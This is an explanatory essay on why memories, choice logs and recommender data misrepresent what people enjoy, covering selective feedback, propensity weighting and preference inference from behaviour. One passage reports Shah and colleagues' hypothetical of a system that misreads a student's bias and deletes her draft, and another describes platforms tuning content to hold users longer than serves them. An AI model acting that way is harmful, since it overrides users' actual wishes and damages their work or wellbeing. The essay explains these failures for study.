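An index at the Shanghai University of Finance and Economics labels the article by Haggag and colleagues as retracted, without giving a reason, while the economics index EconPapers lists it without that label. However, other data show a similar effect. *Attribution Bias in Major Decisions* (Haggag, Patterson and colleagues, 2019) studied cadets at West Point, the US military academy. The academy schedules required introductory courses, so cadets don't choose which ones they take early in the morning. Those who took a subject at 7:30 were about 10% less likely to major in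 it than those who took it later.

UCLA Anderson Review's *Lifelong Decisions Based on a Momentary Mood* adds that the data cover more than 18,000 students from 2001 to 2017. Each extra class a cadet attended just before a course cut the chance of majoring in that subject by about 12%. The effect remained after the researchers accounted for grades, which suggests that it wasn't just tired students learning less and sensibly avoiding subjects they were behind in. Many cadets seem to have blamed a subject, such as chemistry, for how tired they felt in a 7:30 a.m. class.

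Surprise can mislead people in the same way. In an experiment for *Reference Dependence and Attribution Bias*, Bushong and Gagnon-Bartsch (2023) gave people one of two tasks, one more unpleasant than the other. Some knew in advance which they would get, and others got theirs by chance. Hours later, people who had got the less unpleasant task by chance were more willing to do it again than people who had known it was coming, while those who had got the more unpleasant task by chance were less willing than those who had expected it. They apparently mistook their relief or disappointment for a feature of the task.

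This finding makes the concert-goer's behavior harder to explain. If she expects a nine and gets a 5.5, her disappointment should make the concert seem worse than it was, and she should lower her next forecast too far. Instead, she seems to lower it too little, because she blames the poor view and the late train. Each excuse may be true of its own evening, but if something is wrong with the view or the journey at most concerts, her forecast should take that into account.

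People can also be wrong about why they chose something. *Illusory Feelings, Elusive Habits* reports two studies, one of 809 adults deciding whether to help and one of 112 students' coffee drinking. Habit predicted what people did at least as well as moods and other inner states, but people emphasised the inner states when explaining their behaviour. The concert-goer may tell herself that she buys a ticket every month because she loves concerts, when she buys it mainly out of habit.

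### What a log can correct

A log does not fade or drift, so it seems an obvious remedy for a bad memory. But most of the errors in this section concern things that an ordinary log leaves out:

| What she needs to know | Her memory, months later | A typical ticketing log |
|---|---|---|
| When she went and what she chose | Approximate | Exact |
| What she expected | May drift towards what she felt | Missing |
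| How the evening felt | May drift towards what she expected | Missing, or a rating from the next day |
| What else affected it | Partial, with plenty of room for excuses | The date and perhaps the seat |

The app has an advantage in learning from its own mistakes. If it gave her a 90% chance of buying a ticket and she didn't buy one, it can compare the outcome with the stored prediction, which will still be 90%. But it has no record of her forecasts unless it asks for them, and the jellybean study suggests that seeing even one old forecast can help.

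Levine and colleagues also tested 33 people with highly superior autobiographical memory, who can recall personal and public events from decades ago in extraordinary detail. They were no better than other people at predicting how they would feel about events or remembering how they had felt. If people who know exactly what happened each day don't accurately remember their feelings, an app is unlikely to learn those feelings from a list of ticket purchases.

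Ratings help more, but their timing matters. If the app waits until next year to ask the concert-goer for a rating, it will store the 8 she remembers by then instead of the 5.5 she would have entered on the way home. Levine and colleagues describe an experiment in which students tried to recall, a week after an exam, how anxious they had been just before it. Compared with students who didn't yet know their grades, those who had done well underestimated their anxiety and those who had done badly overestimated it.

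A record of repeated choices can contain these distortions too. The students on spring break wanted to repeat the trips they remembered enjoying, so a travel company's repeat bookings may reflect how customers remember their holidays more than how much they enjoyed them at the time. The amusement park's records would show a visitor returning after a sunny day, and a system that inferred liking from choices would attribute the effect of the weather to the park.

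In that case, however, the log could also reveal the mistake. Because it stores the date of every visit, the park could look up the weather and compare people who came on sunny and rainy days. A visitor who has been twice couldn't do this for herself. West Point's records likewise showed an effect that a cadet, who took introductory chemistry only once, could hardly have detected. A long log covering many people can be used to find causes that one person's experience can't reveal, provided that it records the relevant conditions and people encounter them more or less by chance. If cadets had chosen their own timetables, those who disliked chemistry might have taken it at 7:30, and the records would have been much harder to interpret.

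One person's log can sometimes be enough. Suppose the concert-goer rated all thirty-six shows, averaging 4.5 for the eighteen where she stood and 6.5 for the eighteen where she sat. If ratings of each kind vary with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the standard error of the difference is half a point, so a two-point gap is very unlikely to be chance. She would struggle to notice that gap by remembering three years of concerts. The log still wouldn't establish that sitting caused the higher ratings, since she may stand for louder bands, and it would include her tiredness or her company only if she reported them.

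## What happens when disliked options are never tried again

The concert-goer could compare standing with sitting because she kept doing both. If she had given up standing after one bad night, her log would contain only one rating for it, even after three more years of concerts. People usually learn how an option turns out only if they choose it. This is called selective feedback, and it can leave a mistake uncorrected no matter how long someone keeps learning.

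### Giving up on a good restaurant

Suppose a man tries a new restaurant near his office. In the long run, he would rate its lunches 6 out of 10 on average, with a standard deviation of 2, because the menu changes and the kitchen has bad days. The office canteen is always a 5. He keeps going back to the restaurant until his average rating so far drops below 5, then returns to the canteen for good.

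If his ratings follow a bell curve, there is a 31% chance that his first lunch falls below 5 and he never returns. Of a thousand such diners, about 310 would quit after one visit, 440 within five visits, and 470 eventually. All 470 would have gained an average of one point per lunch by staying. The 310 who left after one visit would have rated the canteen 3.7 on average, and they would not eat there again to correct that rating.

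Now suppose the restaurant's true average is 4, which makes the canteen better. There is again a 31% chance that his first lunch misleads him, this time by being better than a 5. If it does, he goes back, and the bad lunches pull his average down. Every diner in this position eventually quits, after about two visits on average. He therefore eats only a few poor lunches when he overestimates a restaurant, but he may miss out on a good one permanently if he underestimates it.

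Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sits on a hot stove lid once and afterwards avoids cold ones too. They used it to explain why people and organizations avoid risk and resist change, tendencies others had attributed to their character. A risky option is more likely to disappoint early, so people who simply learn from experience tend to drop it.

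The man could decide in advance to go four times before judging, which would leave only a 16% chance that his average is below 5. But he would then eat four lunches at every bad restaurant he tried, when two would usually have been enough. Any rule that saves him from bad lunches will sometimes make him give up on a good restaurant.

*Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) shows that the bias appears even if the man only goes less often after bad lunches, rather than stopping altogether. Suppose he goes twice, then ten more times if those lunches averaged above 6, but only once more if they didn't. If the first two averaged a point too high, the next ten dilute them, and his final average will be about a sixth of a point too high. If they averaged a point too low, one more lunch barely dilutes them, and his final average will be about two-thirds of a point too low.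 By Denrell's formula, such diners would underrate the restaurant by 0.28 points on average, and about 59% of them would underestimate it. The bias shrinks if he keeps going.

Denrell also considers ideal Bayesian learners, who weigh each lunch correctly against what they know about restaurants in general. Their beliefs are right on average, but if they go more often to places that start well, most of them still end up below that average, balanced by a minority with high opinions.

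The same reasoning applies to people. *Why Most People Disapprove of Me* points out that we see less of people who make a bad first impression, so bad impressions last longer than good ones. A bad impression is more likely to change if we have to keep seeing the person, as we do with colleagues. Denrell cites research that uses this effect to explain why people underestimate how trustworthy others are.

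The hot stove effect could explain why the concert-goer never tries opera again, if she once sat through a bad one. It does not explain why she still expects nines from concerts, because going back ought to correct that kind of mistake.

### Beans and bees

Fazio, Eiser and Shook (2004), in *Attitude Formation Through Exploration*, tested the effect with a computer game about beans. In the first experiment, 88 students came across 36 kinds of bean, three times each. Eating a bean added or removed ten points of energy, and students had to eat it to find out which. Afterwards, they correctly classified 77% of the harmful beans but only 61% of the good ones.

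To test whether this was only because bad outcomes are more memorable, the researchers told some students in the second experiment what every bean they refused would have done. These students learned the good and bad beans equally well, while those who learned only from the beans they accepted were still worse at recognising good ones. As with the restaurant, the explanation is that a student who wrongly thinks a bean is good will eat it and find out, but one who wrongly thinks it is bad will leave it alone and not learn otherwise.

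In another experiment, students accepted 73% of the beans they saw when good beans added ten points and bad ones took away two. When the stakes were reversed, they accepted 63%, and the gap between how well they knew bad beans and good ones was larger.

However, selective feedback did not cause all of the students' pessimism. Even students who had received full feedback on earlier beans tended to classify new beans as bad. Similarly, someone who has tried every dish on a menu might still be too suspicious of a new one.

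Bad luck starts the mistake in the restaurant example, but Rich and Gureckis (2015), in *The Attentional Learning Trap and How to Avoid It*, showed that people can also keep avoiding good options without any bad luck. They asked 101 people to collect honey from cartoon bees that varied in four features, such as the number of legs and the pattern on the body. Two of the features determined which bees stung. If six-legged spotted bees sting and all others give honey, a player who gets stung a few times may decide that six legs are the problem and avoid every six-legged bee. He never gets stung again, so his rule seems to work, but he misses the honey from the six-legged striped bees. If each friendly bee is worth a point, he collects 8 points instead of 12 from a set of 16 bees.

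Players who saw the outcome for every bee made the right choice 81.5% of the time in a later test, compared with 71.5% for those who saw outcomes only for the bees they approached. The second group was also more likely to be following a one-feature rule. They thought 36% of the hives were dangerous, while the first group thought 28% were. The true figure was 25%.

Rich and Gureckis also ran the task on a computer model of how people learn categories. The model fell into the trap when it received feedback only on the bees it approached, but not when it received feedback on the same proportion of bees picked at random. The amount of evidence was the same in both cases, so the trap came from how the evidence was selected.

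In *The limits of learning*, Rich and Gureckis (2018) found that people still fell into the trap after changes to the task that should have helped. In *Can losses help attenuate learning traps?*, Li, Gureckis and Hayes (2021) found that fewer than a quarter of the players who learned only from their own choices worked out the two-feature rule. The evidence for the trap seems solid. FORRT's online atlas of replications has an entry, also titled *The limits of learning*, that lists two successful replications, one with a standardised effect of 0.46 compared with the original 0.60.

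Li and colleagues found that the trap was weaker when most bees were dangerous but took away only one point, while the few friendly ones gave three. Players were then much more likely to learn the full rule. Li and colleagues suggest that frequent losses make people more attentive. A simpler explanation may be that, with these payoffs, a player with a one-feature rule approaches too many bees instead of too few, so he gets the feedback that would correct his rule.

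Children may be less prone to such traps. *Children are more exploratory and learn more than adults* reports that preschoolers and young schoolchildren explored more than adults in a similar task and understood it better, although exploring can also lead to greater losses.

The simpler version of the effect, in which someone drops a single option after bad luck, has been harder to produce in the laboratory. Rich and Gureckis call this surprisingly difficult, although Denrell considers the experimental support good. Biele, Erev and Ert, in *Learning, risk attitude and hot stoves in restless bandit problems*, found that the typical participant did not learn to avoid risk. The payoffs in their experiments changed over time, which gave people a good reason to retry an option that had disappointed them. The 47% figure for the restaurant follows from a strict rule, and real diners may be more willing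 to return.

### The gap in the log

Suppose the man orders his lunches through an app that records his ratings. After one bad lunch, he never orders from the restaurant again, so the app has only one low rating for it, and its log has the same gap as his experience.

The app can still make better use of that rating than he does. If restaurants like this one have true averages of around 6, with a standard deviation of 1, a first lunch of 3.7 is mostly bad luck. The formula for *k*, the ideal share of an error to correct, gives 1/(1 + 4), or a fifth, so the forecast should fall only to about 5.5, which is still better than the canteen. An app with many diners' records could estimate how much restaurants vary and suggest that he try again.

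This works because he quits on the basis of ratings that the app also has. Statisticians call such data "missing at random", meaning that, given what the log contains, the chance that a rating is missing does not depend on what it would have been. Suppose he also rejects some restaurants because of the smell from the doorway, which he never reports. If the smell predicts how much he would like the food, his ratings are "missing not at random", and a model that does not account for this will overestimate how much he would like the places he avoids. The LaunchCast radio ratings had this problem, since listeners were far more likely to have rated a song they loved than one they hated.

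The app also adds a gap, because he can respond only to restaurants it shows him. If the app ranks a restaurant at the bottom of a long list, he may never see it, and so never place the orders that could move it up.

Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, simulated what happens when a recommender repeatedly learns from choices it has influenced. In the simulation, 100 artificial users with fixed tastes each chose one item per round, and ten new items arrived every round. On average, the users already knew 98% of what an item was worth to them, but they favoured items near the top of the list. Under the simulation's formula, a user would pick the tenth item over the first only if it seemed more than six times as valuable.

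As the recommenders retrained on these choices, users' behaviour became more alike, but users did not get correspondingly more value from the items. Those whose behaviour converged most tended to get less value. Since users' tastes never changed, their behaviour converged because of what the recommenders showed them.

Such a loop also makes a new recommender hard to test on old data. Chaney and colleagues note that the test will favour systems similar to the one that produced the data. If the old app never showed Thai restaurants, a new app that correctly recommends them will seem wrong, because nobody in the data ordered Thai food.

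Real platforms may narrow people's choices less than this simulation suggests. *T-RECS* (Lucherini, Winecoff and colleagues, 2021) reports that quantitative studies have found little evidence of "filter bubbles", in which a system shows people only things similar to what they have already seen. It adds that the effect might appear only over time, so a study of a single moment would miss it, and that simulations of echo chambers contradict one another.

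Whether the gap matters also depends on what the app has to predict. Chaney and colleagues point out that a platform trying to predict what people will select has no reason to correct for users' selectiveness, since that is part of what it is predicting. The man's refusal to return to the restaurant helps the app predict where he will order lunch, but not where he would enjoy eating.

### Giving rare ratings more weight

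One way to correct a log is to give more weight to ratings that had little chance of getting into it. This is inverse propensity weighting, where an item's "propensity" is its chance of receiving a rating. To estimate how much a user would like the items in a catalogue on average, you divide each recorded rating by its propensity, add up the results, and divide by the size of the catalogue:

*estimate* = (1/*N*) × Σ (*r* / *p*)

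Here *N* is the number of items in the catalogue, *r* is a recorded rating, *p* is that item's propensity, and the sum covers only the items with ratings.

Suppose a town has 50 Italian restaurants, which a woman would rate 8, and 50 Thai ones, which she would rate 4. Her true average across all 100 is 6. Each Italian restaurant has an 80% chance of being in her log, and each Thai one has a 20% chance. She will rate about 40 Italian restaurants and 10 Thai ones, so the plain average of her ratings is 7.2. Weighting divides each rating by the restaurant's chance of being in the log, so each Italian rating counts as 8/0.8 = 10 and each Thai rating counts as 4/0.2 = 20. The weighted estimate is (40 × 10 + 10 × 20)/100 = 6.

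The correction gets worse as the Thai restaurants become rarer in her log:

| Chance of rating each Thai restaurant | Plain average | Weighted estimate, on average | Typical error of the weighted estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 7.2 | 6 | 0.6 |
| 2% | 7.9 | 6 | 2.0 |
| 0% | 8 | 4 | 2.0 |

At 2%, she will rate about one Thai restaurant, and that rating has to stand for all 50. If she rates none, the estimate is about 4, and if she rates two, it is about 8. This makes the weighted estimate no more reliable than the plain average, which is 1.9 points too high. With a hundred times as many restaurants of each kind, the weighted estimate would typically miss by only 0.2 points, while the plain average would still be 1.9 points too high.

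If the chance that she tries a Thai restaurant is 0%, more data can't help, because her log has no Thai ratings to weight. The formula effectively counts every Thai restaurant as a zero. A common variant divides by the sum of the weights instead of by *N*, which gives 8, as if all the restaurants were Italian. Both estimates would be the same even if she loved Thai food.

A system can easily give some options exactly zero chance of being shown by accident. An app that always shows its ten highest-ranked restaurants gives the others no chance of appearing, possibly for years if their scores never change.

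The weights also have to be right. A restaurant's propensity is the chance that the app shows it multiplied by the chance that the woman then tries it, since it enters the log only if both happen. If the app chooses partly at random, it can record the first chance exactly. The second depends on her, so someone has to estimate it, as Marlin and colleagues did using ratings of randomly chosen songs.

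### Filling the gap with other people's ratings

The app can also use other users' ratings. Of the thousand diners who tried the new restaurant, about 530 never gave up on it, and their ratings average close to 6. With those ratings, the app could tell the man who left after one bad lunch that he was probably unlucky, which he could not have learned from his own experience without going back.

This assumes the people who stayed have the same taste as the people who left. Suppose instead that half the diners would rate their meals at this restaurant 8 on average, and the other half 4. Nearly everyone who keeps going belongs to the first half, while about 93% of those who quit belong to the second half and are right to stay away. If the app predicted the man's rating from the loyal customers' ratings, it would probably send him back to a restaurant he dislikes. Collaborative filtering tries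 to avoid this by giving more weight to people with similar histories, but his ratings of other restaurants may not show which half he belongs to.

It also assumes that other people have tried what he has not. The thousand diners made their decisions separately, so bad luck drove away only some of them. If they instead all follow the restaurant's public rating and stay away once it drops below 5, one unlucky start can drive everyone away. The calculation is the same as for a single diner, except that a different person eats each lunch, so about 47% of such restaurants would end up empty even though they deserved a 6. Le Mens, Kovacs and colleagues (2023) call this the collective hot stove effect. Pooling data from a million users does not help if they all avoided the same things for the same reason.

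People can also learn from others, but they may find it difficult. In *Decision rule inference limits social escape from learning traps*, Budiono, Hartley and Gureckis (2025) let people who had fallen into a learning trap watch a partner who followed the best rule. This freed a significant number of them, but most stayed trapped, largely because they could not work out the partner's rule from the choices they saw. A recommender could help without explaining any rule, by suggesting a six-legged striped bee to someone who has been avoiding such bees.

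### Showing things at random

An app can fill its own gap by showing some items at random. If it replaces one suggestion in fifty with a random restaurant, every restaurant has some chance of appearing, and the app knows that chance. For the woman who likes Italian food, a random restaurant averages 6 points, compared with 8 for the suggestion it replaces. If she took every suggestion, her average would fall by 0.04 points per meal.

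A company can spread random trials over many people. If a music service with 10,000 albums plays one listener a random album each week, 10,000 plays would take about 192 years. With a million listeners, each album would reach about 100 people every week. Their ratings would show how much people in general like the album, but the service would still have to infer whether this listener would like it.

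Recent studies suggest that companies have good reasons to limit exploration. *Item-centric Exploration for Cold Start Problem* (2025) describes live experiments on a recommender that has to find audiences for new items, about which it has little data. The researchers added a filter that made the system more selective about which users saw these items. The system showed the new items 20% less often, yet users were more satisfied and the range of items it could recommend grew.

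This is encouraging for new items, but it doesn't test random exploration. If a filter sends each item only to people who are likely to enjoy it, the system learns little about everyone else. That makes it harder to discover when the filter has excluded people who might have liked the item.

*Modeling User Exploration Saturation* (2026) tested several recommendation methods on existing datasets and found that more exploration did not steadily make recommendations more useful. On data from the music service Last.fm, one matrix factorization method got steadily worse as exploration increased, while a method that recommends the most popular items fluctuated. Elsewhere, sharp declines were less common and gains levelled off quickly. The paper measured usefulness by how often recommendations matched what a listener played next, so recommending an album that the listener would have loved but never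 came across counts as a failure. The results therefore show how exploration affects predictions of people's next choices, but not how much listeners would have enjoyed the albums they missed.

Random display also solves only part of the problem, because the user still has to try what the app shows. LaunchCast's listeners could play a clip of each random song before rating it, and the students who learned to talk to strangers were told to start the conversations. An ordinary app can put the restaurant back on the man's screen, but he remembers a bad lunch there and will probably scroll past it. A voucher for a free lunch might bring him back, but he might then rate the food more highly because he didn't pay for it.

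## What choices reveal and what they leave out

A log has gaps wherever someone has stopped trying an option, and the choices it contains still need interpreting. A model can infer how much a user values two films from which one she picks, but only with an assumption about how people choose. If she was wrong about what she would enjoy, the usual assumption leads the model to repeat her mistake.

### From choices to values

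Most models assume that people tend to pick what they value most, but sometimes pick something else at random, especially when the options are close. In symbols,

*P*(option) ∝ exp(*β* × *value*)

The probability of picking an option is proportional to the exponential of its value. The number *β* measures how consistent the person is. If it is 0, she picks at random, and as it grows she picks the best option almost every time. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, call this the most popular model of random choice for working out people's goals from their behaviour. With only two options, it becomes

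*P*(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*β* × (*value of A* − *value of B*)))

Suppose a woman chooses every evening between a crime drama, A, and a nature documentary, B. She expects to enjoy the drama at 8 out of 10 and the documentary at 6. She would actually enjoy the drama at 5, because it leaves her tense, and the documentary at 7. If her expectations never change and her *β* is 2, she picks the drama on 98% of evenings.

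The app infers the difference in value between the two options from her choices. After 100 evenings, its log contains 98 dramas and 2 documentaries. The difference that best explains these choices is ln(98/2)/2, or about 1.9 points in favour of the drama, which is almost exactly the difference between her expectations. Her experiences differ by 2 points in favour of the documentary, and if she chose by those, she would watch the drama on about two evenings in a hundred.

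As in the album example, a longer log only makes the app's wrong estimate more precise. After 10,000 evenings, the estimate would settle at 2 points in favour of the drama, with a standard error of about 0.04. The app would still predict her next choice correctly 98% of the time, so checking its predictions would not reveal the error.

Choices also reveal only differences. She would make the same choices if she expected a 4 and a 2, so the log can't show whether she loves both programmes or barely tolerates them. It also can't separate the size of the difference from her consistency, since a one-point difference with a *β* of 4 produces the same choices. Neither ambiguity affects which programme the app ranks first.

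Now suppose she also rates each programme after watching it, and her ratings vary from evening to evening with a standard deviation of 2. The 98 ratings of the drama average about 5, with a standard error of 0.2, so the app learns that she doesn't enjoy it much. But the app has only two ratings of the documentary, and their average will typically be off by about 1.4 points. It would have no ratings of the documentary at all if she had picked the drama every time.

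An app that combined the two kinds of evidence carelessly could do even worse. She rates the drama 5, and her choices suggest that the documentary is 2 points worse, so the app might conclude that she would rate the documentary 3, when she would actually rate it 7. Subtracting the 2 points makes no sense because they come from her choices, which reflect what she expected to enjoy, while her ratings describe what she experienced.

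### Goals and mistakes

Armstrong and Mindermann proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) that even a more capable model can't tell from behaviour alone that a user is making a mistake. They split a person into a goal, called a reward function, and a "planner", the process that turns the goal into behaviour, including any biases. An observer sees only the behaviour and has to infer both.

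Many pairs of goal and planner fit the woman's evenings equally well:

| What she wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|
| The drama | Sensibly |
| The documentary | She wrongly expects to prefer the drama |
| Neither more than the other | She picks the drama out of habit |
| To avoid the drama | She reliably picks what she wants least |

The general proof pairs any goal with a planner that would produce the observed behaviour whatever the goal was. That pair fits the evidence perfectly, so the evidence can't rule out the goal. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, so a longer log would not help.

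When several theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that this rule doesn't exclude the theory in the last row of the table, even though it seems like the kind of theory the rule should exclude. They measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

Any explanation of her behaviour has to contain enough information to reproduce it, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest description of that behaviour. But a silly explanation can consist of that description plus a brief instruction, such as "whatever she does is what she wants", which makes it about as short as any explanation can be. Reversing an explanation also adds very little length. If a program describes her as wanting the drama and choosing well, adding two minus signs turns it into one that describes her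 as hating the drama and choosing as badly as possible.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without proving it, that the sensible explanation is longer than the silly ones because it would have to specify how strong each bias is in each situation. For example, irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for goods, seemingly more for chocolate than for wine. The whole result depends somewhat on the programming language, since someone could design one in which the right answer is very short. They therefore limit the result to "reasonable" languages, in which steps like adding a minus sign take little code.

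People nevertheless judge each other's goals all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" that they did not learn from observing behaviour. The two hope that a model given a few minimal assumptions of this kind could learn the rest from data.

If we assume that the woman's ratings roughly match how she felt, her ratings of both programmes would be enough to show that she prefers the documentary. That assumption seems mild enough that few people would object to it, although giving a rating is also a kind of behaviour, so in principle the theorem still applies and she might give fives to evenings she adored. The theorem is a stronger objection to systems that record only clicks and purchases, because they need an assumption about how people's choices relate to their enjoyment, and psychologists have good evidence that this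 relationship is unreliable.

### Assuming a particular mistake

One reply is to model people's mistakes explicitly. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) does this for temptation and false beliefs. One of its examples is someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model that treats every departure from her goals as random noise will predict her smoking well but infer that she wants to smoke.

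The paper's main example is a small simulated town with a vegetarian café and a doughnut shop. Its simulated residents value a meal less the further away it is. They divide its value by 1 + *kd*, where *d* is the delay and *k* is how impatient they are. Suppose Alice values the café at 10 and doughnuts at 6, and her *k* is 1. From home, the doughnut shop is four steps away and the café is six. The doughnuts are worth 6/5, or 1.2, and the café is worth 10/7, or about 1.4, so she sets off for the café. But at the door of the doughnut shop, the doughnuts are worth 6 and the café, still two steps away, is worth only 10/3, or about 3.3, so she goes in for doughnuts.

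A model that accounts for this kind of impatience can learn from her route. If she had wanted doughnuts all along, she would have gone to a nearer branch. Someone who knows her own weakness might take a long detour to avoid passing the shop, which also suggests that she prefers the café.

Evans and colleagues gave their model three trips by one simulated person, who ate doughnuts twice and took a detour to the café once. The model put the probability that this person preferred the café at 0.59. Of the 50 people they asked, 54% agreed that the person preferred the café, with a margin of error of 7 points. This suggests that counting choices isn't the only plausible way to infer preferences, though the people were close to evenly split. The study shows only that the model's inference matched the view of most human observers. Because the person was simulated, it can't show how well the method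 would recover a real person's preferences.

The method avoids Armstrong and Mindermann's result by allowing only a few kinds of mistake. For the woman watching television, the model would need to account for her overestimating the drama by 3 points and underestimating the documentary by 1. It could then subtract the combined 4-point error from the drama's 2-point lead inferred from her choices, which correctly puts the documentary 2 points ahead.

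To correct an inference from choices, a model needs to know how a person's forecasting errors differ between options. Knowing only that people generally expect too much would not help, because an equal error in both forecasts cancels out, as it did when Ana compared two evenings out. Researchers have studied differences in error between options much less than errors in the overall level of forecasts.

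### Learning the mistake from data

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, warn that a model that assumes the wrong bias can reach absurd conclusions about what a person wants. They describe a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline after several late nights because she underestimated the work. A model that assumes she is impatient might conclude that she enjoys the late nights, and delete her draft so that she can write it again.

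Shah and colleagues tried to learn people's planning mistakes instead. They simulated people moving around a grid where seven squares gave rewards or penalties. Some planned perfectly, while others were impatient, short-sighted, overconfident or underconfident, with or without random noise. The researchers used a neural network to infer from these movements both how the simulated people planned and which squares they wanted to reach. They scored each method by how much of the available reward someone would collect by following the goals it had inferred.

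Assuming perfect planning earned 67% of the reward on average, and assuming random noise earned 80%. Learning the bias earned 90% when the network was first trained on examples that included the person's goals, and 86% when it instead started from the assumption that people plan nearly perfectly and then adjusted.

Without either kind of help, the network recovered almost nothing, as Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem would suggest. But it was very good at predicting behaviour. Here are the results for simulated people who planned perfectly:

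| How the network learned | Moves predicted correctly in new grids | Share of reward earned |
|---|---|---|
| Starting from nearly perfect planning | 64% | 88.5% |
| With no starting assumption | 72% | 2.6% |

The network that better predicted people's moves had learned almost nothing about what they wanted, so a company that chose between the two networks by the accuracy of their predictions would choose the wrong one.

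Using a neural network to learn the bias also introduced errors. When an exact model of planning replaced the network, the goals inferred for these perfect planners earned 98% of the reward. Shah and colleagues concluded that the network's inaccuracy outweighed the benefit of learning biases, and that systems will need some built-in knowledge of how people err. They also assumed that a person makes the same kind of mistake across similar tasks, which they acknowledged is a strong assumption. It may not hold for the woman, who might misjudge crime dramas but not restaurants.

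### When mistakes are informative

Someone who makes mistakes can be easier to learn from than someone who doesn't. If the woman always picked the option she expected to like more, she would choose the drama every time, whether she expected it to be better by 2 points or by 4. If she is somewhat inconsistent, with a *β* of 1, she picks it 88% of the time in the first case and 98% in the second, so the app can estimate how strongly she prefers the drama from how often she picks it.

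Chan and colleagues found that other mistakes can help too. They simulated a driver with one of four sets of goals, which differed in how much she cared about speed. When she planned seven steps ahead, she merged between two other cars whatever her goals were, so an observer learned almost nothing about them. When she planned only three steps ahead, she drove off the road to overtake the car in front if she cared enough about speed, and merged if she didn't. Watching the short-sighted driver removed about half of the observer's uncertainty about her goals.

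In simpler simulations, all but one of the types of irrationality tested made people's goals easier to infer when set to the right strength. The exception was a model of how people perceive gains and losses.

But the observer has to know what kind of mistake the person makes. When Chan and colleagues treated systematic mistakes as random noise, the results were sometimes worse than if they had ignored the behaviour and kept their initial guess. Knowing the type of mistake but not its strength was often enough to do better than assuming noise. This is encouraging, since nobody could measure every user's biases exactly, but all of this evidence comes from simulations.

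The simulated people know what they would enjoy but make mistakes in pursuing it. Their true goals still affect what they do, so a good enough model can find traces of those goals in their choices. The woman watching television, however, acts on a false belief about what she enjoys. If her experience never changes her expectations, it doesn't affect her choices, and no model of her planning could recover it from them.

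Evans and colleagues' approach might still apply to her, because they also modelled people with false beliefs, such as thinking that a closed noodle shop is open. An app could treat "I will enjoy the drama" as the same kind of belief, but it would need evidence beyond her choices to show that the belief is false. It could look up a shop's opening hours, but she would have to report whether she enjoyed the drama.

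### Two selves and one log

People also make choices that they don't endorse even at the time. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares a social media platform to a party host who sees that a guest has emptied the bowl of crisps. The guest obviously likes crisps, so the host could refill the bowl, but the guest may be hoping that someone will take it away.

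Kleinberg and colleagues model a user as two selves. The impulsive self reacts to whatever is on the screen. The reflective self thinks ahead and decides whether to open the app, but can close it only when the last item did not leave the impulsive self wanting more. The researchers count the reflective self's preferences as the user's real ones. They also assume that the platform wants to make users happy but observes only how long they stay.

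Four numbers describe a visit. While the user is still interested, each item is worth *v* to her on average, and her time is worth *W* elsewhere. After each item, there is a probability *q* that she remains interested. There is also a probability *p* that an item hooks her impulsive self, which the paper calls "moreishness". If she opens the app at all, then on average

*items viewed* = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

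*value of the visit* = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

In each formula, the first part covers the items she wants to see, and the second covers those she sees after she has lost interest but can't leave. The items in the second part make the visit longer but reduce its value.

Suppose *v* is 2, *W* is 1 and *q* is 0.8, and the platform gradually makes its videos more moreish:

| Moreishness (*p*) | Average videos per visit | Value of the visit to her |
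|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0, because she stops visiting | 0 |

For most of the table, the platform sees steady improvement. Then she suddenly quits, although by the platform's own measure she was one of its happiest users. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if a platform can change only moreishness, the level that keeps people watching longest leaves them with no benefit. In this example, that happens when *p* is five-sixths and she watches ten videos per visit.

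She would also watch ten videos per visit if *p* were 0 and the videos held her interest longer, with a *q* of 0.9. That visit would be worth 10 to her. The average visit length is the same in both cases, so the platform can't tell from it whether she is enjoying herself or wasting her evening.

Longer visits can be worse for users even without moreish videos. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if the content that keeps people longest differs from the content that serves them best, it must either be more moreish or hold their interest longer while giving them less value per item. An example of the second kind is a long series of instructional videos that covers what one short video could explain.

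They also prove that maximising engagement works well if no content is very moreish and all of it has roughly equal value. They compare such content to salad, which a host can safely keep refilling. It is hard to tell whether a platform's content is moreish, but there are clues. If visits get longer while fewer people come, it probably is. Having the app suggest a break also helps, because people who leave at once were probably no longer interested.

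The number of visits is informative only because the reflective self in this model forecasts well. She knows on average how much she will enjoy the videos and how likely she is to get stuck. The concert-goer who expects nines has the opposite problem. She can leave a dull concert, but she keeps going back because she expects the next one to be better than it will be. As a user in this model, she might keep opening the app long after her visits stopped being worthwhile.

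### The inversion problem

In *The Inversion Problem*, Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan, Jens Ludwig and Manish Raghavan (2023) argue more broadly that clicks are indirect measurements, and that designers need a psychological theory to work back from them to what a person wants. They compare clicks to a submarine's sonar, which measures how long sound takes to return, when the commander wants to know where the other ships are. Physics links the two, because the speed of sound depends on the water's temperature, pressure and salinity. More data alone will not solve this "inversion problem", they say, because better predictions of behaviour need not reveal more about the mind behind it.

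The paper uses "preferences" to mean what people would choose if they chose more deliberately. This is close to considered preference, whereas the drama and documentary example concerns experienced liking. A theory of self-control might help with considered preference but do little for experienced liking.

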